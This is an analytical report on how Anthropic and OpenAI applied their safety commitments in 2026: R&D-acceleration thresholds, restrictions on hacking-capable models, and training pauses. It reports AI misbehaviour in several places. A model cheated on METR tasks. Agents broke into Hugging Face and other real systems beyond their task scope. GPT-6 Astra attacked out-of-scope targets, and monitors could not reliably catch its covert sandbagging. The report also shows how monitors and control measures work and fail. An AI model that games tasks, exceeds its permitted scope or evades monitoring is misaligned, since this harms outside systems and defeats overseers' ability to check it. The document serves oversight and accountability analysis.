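Anthropic had also relied on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered automated research, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based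 on the report alone.

The automated tests were also becoming less informative. In a post on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, wunan quoted a critique of an Anthropic system card. The critique complained that the model scored close to the maximum on all the company's tests of AI research, so the tests provided little evidence against a dramatic acceleration.

Controlled experiments should be more reliable than surveys, but they have become harder to run. METR (2026) had been comparing how fast software developers worked with and without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed had held back some tasks from the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment was missing the tasks on which AI helped most, so it probably underestimated the benefit.

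METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. It ran into a different problem when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the model cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR still judged that the model would not enable fully automated research. This may well have been right, but with a range that wide, the judgement must have depended on something other than the score.

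### Anthropic declares the threshold met

In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than twofold. It had invited METR to examine the question, and METR spent 11 weeks working with internal data, including scores for unreleased models, before reporting in November. The estimates from those months are similar, but they rest on different data and do not form a single series.

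| Estimate, 2026 | Pace of progress relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, October | About 1.7 |
| METR, from benchmark scores, November | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement, November | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

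In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR objected that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

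METR believed that AI was causing most of the speed-up by October, and Rodriguez gives METR's best guess as about 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. Hiring, new data or a breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not easily explain why it had lasted. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but such self-reports are a poor measure of the pace of progress.

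Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up could help other developers go faster. That concern is serious, and it will apply to any good evidence about how AI speeds up research.

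On 9 November, four days after METR's reports, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz thought METR's findings left no room for confidence that the model was below the threshold. METR's main estimate was for a later internal model, but he considered the two models reasonably close in ability.

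The next day, Anthropic declared in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that the threshold had been met. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. This does not contradict the system card, which was about one model. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the previous version of the prospectus, the company had admitted that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

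The declaration fits Karnofsky's argument that a company will admit danger more readily when the admission doesn't force it to stop. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and other AI systems, and some of this monitoring had already begun. In August, automated monitors were checking the actions of about 30,000 AI agents working at once on its main internal platform. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

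The promises to delay also depend on how close Anthropic's competitors are and how careful they have been. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could seldom show that it has a clear lead.

### Whether a doubling is the right place for the line

The threshold seems well placed as a warning. If METR is right that Anthropic could have crossed it in July while the risk was still low, a company that responded then would have some time to prepare. It also makes sense to let Anthropic act on what it expects, because benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after the research has happened.

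Anthropic did eventually trigger the threshold, but it is too vague for anyone else to say when Anthropic should have done so. A difference between 1.97 and 2 means nothing when the plausible range runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic acted on its biology threshold when it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it. By that standard, the private figures behind the August report were already high enough to act on. Anthropic could remove much of the ambiguity by stating in advance what probability of a doubling would count, and by letting an outside evaluator with access to the redacted evidence decide whether that probability had been reached.

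### Waiting before a model works on its successor

In the 30 November essay that announced a six-week training delay, Amodei described a rule that doesn't require anyone to measure acceleration. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. He called the rule an experiment and asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compared such a wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running out of control. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next.

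The length of the wait matters because Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, or one every month or two. At that rate, a 14-day wait would keep each new model out of this research for perhaps a quarter to half of the time before its successor was ready. Meanwhile, the previous model, which might be nearly as good, could continue the research. A wait of 60 to 90 days would often keep a model out until its successor had finished training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out the gap between the wait Anthropic has adopted and the one Amodei recommends for everybody.

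Amodei has a reason to want a law, because a company that waits alone may fall behind. A Google executive said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had said a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials such a law would empower. He also expected the large developers to write the rules in their own favour.

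Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that Anthropic alone enforces the 14-day rule and decides what counts as safety work. This is a weakness because better tools for running experiments or finding bugs can serve both safety work and other research. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check which models did what and when. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators and give them employee-like access, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit them. But Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have so far given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

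## Hacking ability: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Defenders need hacking skill as much as attackers do, because they have to find a flaw in a browser or an operating system before they can repair it. If a developer blocks all help with hacking, the flaws remain until someone with a less restricted model finds them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had a new model that found serious flaws in widely used software, and each limited who could use that ability. Anthropic's response was stricter at first, although OpenAI had set out in 2023 what it would do in this situation and Anthropic had made no such promise.

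### Mythos Preview goes to defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. In the announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would not be careful with them, and wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

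Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All the access was for defence, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, though that figure does not show how many had been repaired. Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* says the new partners included power, water and telephone companies and healthcare providers, which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on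 most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

No if-then commitment seems to have required any of this. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, then six weeks old, set out a plan for four abilities, and hacking was not one of them. The lack of a threshold may have made it easier to act, because staff did not have to argue about whether the model had crossed one. But it also meant that outsiders could not have predicted the restriction, or accused Anthropic of breaking its word if it had put the model on sale without it.

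### The institute's simulated attacks

When a company calls its product too dangerous to sell, the claim also advertises the product, so independent testing matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on hacking exercises and simulated computer networks. One of the simulations, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that ends with control of the entire network. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, with continued improvement on the short exercises and significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

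In May the institute tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was really twice as reliable on The Last Ones. Its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, since the earlier version had never succeeded on that test.

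A model's success rate on a long attack can rise suddenly because small gains in reliability at each step compound. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that a single failure ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 3% of its attempts. At 96.3% it will finish 30%, and at 98.4% it will finish 60%. This is a simplification, because in a real attack a model can retry a step or find another route. Still, a model that fails nearly every attempt could need only a modest gain in reliability to succeed most of the time, which is a reason for its developer to prepare safeguards before the first success.

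The tests also used simulated networks that nobody was defending, which are easier to take over than a bank's. The results therefore do not show how often Mythos Preview would have succeeded against a competent security team. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the institute was already building harder simulations with active defences.

AISI published its first results after Anthropic had announced the restriction, which Anthropic attributed to the flaws the model had found. AISI's work therefore probably did more to confirm the decision than to cause it. The results were still useful because they gave partners and governments, who had to decide how seriously to take Anthropic's warning, evidence from a tester with no commercial interest in the model.

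### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

At the start of June, Anthropic said it would not make Mythos widely available without "highly robust safeguards" (quoted by Engadget). On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners, so it had presumably decided by then that its safeguards were strong enough.

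Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national. The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that it took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check who was a foreigner, so it disabled both models for everyone.

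It is unclear whether a test result prompted the order. Anthropic's statement, reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), says only that the government cited national security authorities. The Hacker News links the order to a jailbreak. If that link is right, the government was reacting to evidence that Fable 5's protections could fail. This is a kind of test result, but it concerns safeguards and is quite different from a score that crosses a published threshold. The model's hacking ability was already known, because Anthropic had been warning about it for two months.

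The order was poorly suited to the problem. American criminals can use a jailbreak as well as foreign ones can, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. Vetted organisations using Mythos 5 for defence also lost access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the order an escalation in the American use of export controls on frontier models.

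Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls in a letter dated 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day, but it would fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, as RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reports. Mythos 5 returned for a set of American organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic also limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a small set of vetted organisations, according to notices listed on its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

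The suspension is partial evidence against Alfour's complaint that nobody could make a company respond to danger. The American government forced Anthropic to suspend a frontier model within days of its release. But officials acted after the launch, under a general power over exports, and apparently without having said beforehand what finding would make them act. A developer could not have learned from the episode what would get its next model banned.

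### OpenAI's rule for "Critical"

OpenAI had tried to settle such questions in advance with a safety framework. It published the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. In both versions, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, meaning systems built to resist attack, when given only a broad goal. In version 2, OpenAI kept the second criterion but changed the first and much of what follows from the rating.

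| | Version of 2023 | Version of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model must be able to exploit unknown flaws | "all software projects" | "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Further development of a Critical model | Only with protections that bring the remaining risk down to High or lower | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards fit for this level |
| Release | Only if the remaining risk is Medium or lower | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
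| Outside checks | Independent audits of tests and protections | Outside testing where OpenAI thinks it warranted and finds it feasible |
| Rivals that lack safeguards | No clause | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on conditions |

The newer version makes the rating easier to reach. A model that could break into all software could do almost anything on a computer, so a developer that waited for one would act too late. But the required response became less definite. The 2023 version required protections to be sufficient by the time a model reached the level. The 2025 version requires a halt to development only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable standards, although its main text also says that safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

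The clause on rivals resembles the one in the second version of Anthropic's policy. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own safeguards in that area. To do so, it must judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, say publicly that it is making the change, and stay more protective than the rival. It must also share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

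These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. OpenAI defended the Astra release by arguing that its safeguards were good enough, and did not base its defense on what rivals were doing.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review written when version 2 came out, called the High threshold for hacking vague and said the Critical one sounded extremely high. The reviewer liked the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI reached the threshold sixteen months later, and by then the complaint about assurance mattered more.

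### Astra's four weeks

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical. It had concluded this the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection of the weights. Automated monitors would also read the model's reasoning wherever it worked as an agent, and staff would step in when they saw something risky.

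This speed is impressive, but it shows how little warning OpenAI had. In a worked example in the 2023 framework, OpenAI forecasts a Critical hacking risk six months ahead and doesn't continue training the model until protections are in place. In 2026, however, OpenAI already had the model, and it had first treated a model as High in hacking only in February.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some Astra training and testing met the new requirements and that a significant number of other jobs were still paused. OpenAI was moving safety work to the secure systems first. If a monitor raised its most serious kind of alert, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as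 the work being monitored, a substantial amount for a company that is always short of computing power.

Astra's test results caused only part of the slowdown. OpenAI had also paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and it described the two causes together.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

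The most convincing test was closer to real work. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a hardened target and some standard tools, and supervised without offering any ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to try again on the public version, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. Astra also produced a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

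Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, was more reserved. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Astra solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that criminals could use the model to put real systems at meaningful risk, but reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

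The two sets of results may differ partly because OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 assistant copies of itself, while Irregular worked without public internet access. OpenAI and Irregular may also have meant different things by "hardened". A stricter reader of the framework could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and rated Astra only High. OpenAI chose the higher rating, which counts in its favour because companies had usually resolved such doubts in the past by finding that a model fell short.

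OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The standard version refuses advanced hacking work, including writing a demonstration that a flaw can be exploited, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. At first, only a group of testers could use the model for such work. Defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

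OpenAI opened Astra to users 27 days after first suspecting that it had reached the highest danger level and two days after confirming this. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview and its successors from the public for nine weeks, though no rule required it to. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had strengthened its hacking safeguards with each model since February and didn't have to start from nothing. OpenAI also said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It didn't give the original release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

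### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI mostly followed the letter of its 2025 framework. The framework calls for a "halt" to development until the company has specified adequate standards. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue. But it announced those stricter controls on the same day it announced the danger, and the framework, read literally, requires a halt only until the standards are written down. OpenAI went further by keeping the noncompliant work paused until it complied.

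It is harder to say whether the standards were good enough. The 2025 framework sets a safeguards standard for High capability but leaves the one for Critical until later. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. That update would have been the natural place to publish the missing standard, early enough for critics to find fault with it. On 18 August, when Astra may already have passed the Critical threshold, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version before it released Astra.

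OpenAI did not strictly break a promise here, because it had only stated an expectation. But it ended up choosing the standard for its most dangerous model while preparing to launch that model. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, recommended accepting the safeguards, and the company's leadership agreed. They relied on an internal report, which the system card only summarizes because some of the details could help attackers.

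The published evidence on misuse is encouraging but incomplete. On OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks aimed at hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests without other safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring were supposed to catch much of the remaining 8.5%. A determined attacker can try many times, however, so the chance of stopping every attempt matters more than the refusal rate for a single one. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adjusted their approach over many attempts, and reported an improvement over earlier models.

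The other danger was that Astra might attack something without being asked to. To guard against this, OpenAI relied on better training and on monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. OpenAI admitted in the system card that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

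That admission is worrying in a document about test results, but it matters less for the hacking rating because Astra did not hide its hacking ability and OpenAI acted on it. Some monitoring results were also better. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, a monitor that could see both its actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack.

The UK institute found a similar weakness before Astra's release. In 93% of samples, Astra followed instructions about what its written reasoning should contain, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had too little time to test whether Astra would do so.

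### A finding published after release

At launch, OpenAI called Astra its best-behaved model. The company had built a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would exceed its permitted scope when given a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

On 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began, the UK institute published results from its tests of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The model attacked simulated targets outside the scope of its task, unprompted, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

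Astra behaved perfectly in OpenAI's test but was more than four times as bad as its predecessor in the government institute's. Both results may well be correct. OpenAI designed its test around a failure it already knew about and was training its models to avoid, and good behaviour there might not carry over to a different situation. The institute's figure also depends partly on hacking ability, because if two models are equally likely to try to attack the wrong target, the better hacker will succeed more often. The institute tested Astra without the classifiers that are switched on in the released version, so its result shows how much depends on those classifiers rather than what customers would see.

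Because of this distinction, OpenAI faces fairly light requirements under the 2025 framework. The company can argue that a model is safe either because it behaves well or because monitoring and other controls will stop it when it doesn't. The 2023 version was stricter about Critical models, and required dependable evidence that they would not start such tasks unless explicitly instructed. The result of nearly three runs in ten would have been hard to reconcile with that requirement. But Astra might not have counted as Critical under the 2023 wording, in which case the requirement would not have applied.

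The institute can tell a developer about a problem long before it tells the public, so publication dates can mislead readers about when the developer knew. In a routine hacking test that began in July, models attacked systems that their instructions had placed off limits. Two of the 19 recorded incidents involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute informed OpenAI on 3 August. Independent test results on Astra had also reached OpenAI before its launch. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the system card described tests in which Astra attacked simulated software maintainers, but the launch announcement left them out. Those attacks resemble the ones that the institute later reported.

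When OpenAI released Astra, it therefore probably knew roughly what the institute would later publish and judged its safeguards adequate, a judgement in which the institute had no say.

Publishing the result could still lead to action. OpenAI runs Astra on its own computers, so it can tighten the classifiers or withdraw the model at any time, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. Customers can avoid leaving Astra to work unattended near systems that matter to them. Other evaluators can try to reproduce the result, and readers of the next launch announcement can give less weight to a score of 0% on a company's own test. But a late result cannot prevent harm in the weeks before it appears. By then customers have also begun to depend on the model, so withdrawing it is more disruptive than delaying the launch would have been.

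There is some sign that criticism affected OpenAI's system card for Astra. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the card to explain how its behaviour tests related to the model's training, and added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. The institute's figures seem to have had less effect on OpenAI's products. On 29 September, the day after the figures appeared, OpenAI added an appendix to the card for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. It must have planned dots before then, and if it already knew of the finding, it had presumably taken it into account. OpenAI did hold back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over a similar failure to stay within scope, but it found that failure in its own tests.

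## Training pauses after AI agents broke into real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the end of August, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that they had stopped part of their training. These halts began with an accident, whereas developers' safety frameworks mostly tie a halt in training to a capability threshold.

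OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. Each agent was a running copy of a model working on a problem from a very difficult test, and many began to look for answers elsewhere. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, by METR's count. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which the company did not name.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to agents that kept trying to solve problems they couldn't solve. Before the incident, its models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, so someone who read only the scores would not have noticed it.

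### What OpenAI stopped after the break-in

OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company shut down a service it used for training that day. OpenAI also suspended research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and quarantined the weights of the internal model most responsible. Staff then reviewed each job separately before letting it resume.

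OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for longer. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and an automatic system rewards its successes. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in this training for its latest models intended for release. The announcement used the past tense, so outsiders apparently learned of the pause only after it ended. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had held its largest planned run until 28 August, 39 days after it traced the break-in. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued.

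Before resuming training, OpenAI attacked its own research systems to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring to more of the work. For the largest run, it also wanted evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked and its models behaved as intended, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

OpenAI decided for itself when it had met these conditions. The security company CrowdStrike had helped OpenAI check its account of the incident, and METR and the non-profit Redwood Research had investigated the agents' behaviour. But the published conditions did not require approval from any of them for a restart.

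OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra's hacking results as reasons for slowing down. It halted the first work in July, and the Astra results came in the first week of August, so the break-in must have caused the first halt. The results then led OpenAI to pause further work on Astra, which means a test also stopped some development. Because OpenAI did not give the dates of the two-week pause, it is harder to say which reason mattered more for that pause.

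OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a broader explanation, writing that the company had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, but the hacking results would explain his statement equally well.

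None of OpenAI's promises clearly covered the break-in. Its framework requires it to halt development only at the Critical level, and the model most responsible was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not rated Critical. The company acknowledged that it now needed to go beyond the framework. It deserves credit for stopping when no rule required it to, but outsiders had no published standard to cite if they objected to the restart.

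### An earlier pause inside OpenAI

OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a pause it had made some weeks earlier, on the same day it traced the break-in. The company had given staff limited, monitored access to a model that could work unattended for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed, and OpenAI withdrew access.

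OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that could interrupt a session and alert the user. To check the monitor, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

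This pause is evidence that OpenAI would stop using a model before anyone outside had suffered much harm. It also caused fairly little disruption, since it affected the internal use of one model and no customers. The replay could test only for failures that OpenAI already knew about. During the same months, agents based on other models were misbehaving in OpenAI's training runs, and those runs continued.

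### What Anthropic stopped

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, prompting Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three organisations whose systems Claude models had entered without permission. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. All three incidents happened in tests involving Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra for OpenAI.

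Also on 24 July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, three days before it notified the affected organisations and six days before it told the public. It did not name Opus 5 among the models involved, and it said that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its response had included pausing external hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. For several weeks, it had also paused the higher-risk environments in which it trained such models. These environments are sets of tasks, with accompanying software and scoring rules, on which a model practises during reinforcement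 learning.

Outside testers could resume once they had committed to a list of precautions. Anthropic restarted most of its reinforcement learning after adding a new monitor to the higher-risk environments. At the end of August, some environments were still paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until a better version of the monitor was ready. Anthropic made these decisions itself, though it planned to have METR independently review the incidents.

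Anthropic had an experimental reason to examine training as well as the tests. It suspected that models learn to behave recklessly when they train in environments that reward cheating, so it trained a model in 80 of them. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems to do well on its task. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. Anthropic did not claim that cheating in training was the only cause, but the result makes pausing to inspect training environments seem a sensible response.

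Pausing evaluations is more awkward, because a developer that stops testing for hacking ability protects other people's systems from its tests but also stops learning how dangerous its next model is. The pause helps only if the developer holds back new models until testing resumes, or already knows enough about how dangerous they are.

Anthropic's public statements during this period were hard to reconcile with what it later disclosed. According to Axios, Anthropic said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By then it had probably already paused training in the higher-risk environments. The statement could still be true if Anthropic meant that it would not need to stop whole training runs, but few readers in August would have guessed that some training had stopped.

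Fortune (2026) noted that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. That gave them a reason to avoid both delays and another break-in.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got limited internet access and used it to reach a public chatbot while trying to work out who had written a blog post. A monitor detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report.

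The 30-minute limit OpenAI set in August applied only to the most serious alerts, and the company found that its monitor had rated some similar cases too low in severity. When an agent had not obtained the information it was seeking, staff also sometimes assumed that it had not got out. The promised response was therefore slow partly because someone first had to classify the event correctly. A response to a capability score similarly depends on someone deciding that the score has crossed a threshold.

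OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported that the pause lasted 11 days, which means it began on the day of the incident. Work on products continued, and OpenAI published its system card appendix on dots during the pause.

OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026). In one case, agents had posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being instructed to. In another, they had found developer keys at the Department of Education. These cases may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but it had stopped training before it disclosed them.

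OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found, and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting down a run. It then resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI did not resume training the model from the September incident and planned to start a new run instead.

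*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood had reported several weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

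A condition like this is demanding only if the company is hard to satisfy. OpenAI seems to have searched seriously for flaws, since it found some that nobody had known about. But an outsider could not check a standard like "when we are confident", and OpenAI did not tell the public that it had met the condition until three weeks later.

### How long the evidence lay unused

The companies often had records of an incident long before they acted on it. According to a chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models during hacking tests, and Irregular had run Meta's tests.

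| Incident | When it happened | When the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | From April | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems | May | 18 September |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian health services portal | 18 June | 10 September, to the Australian government |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | By 11 July | 21 July |
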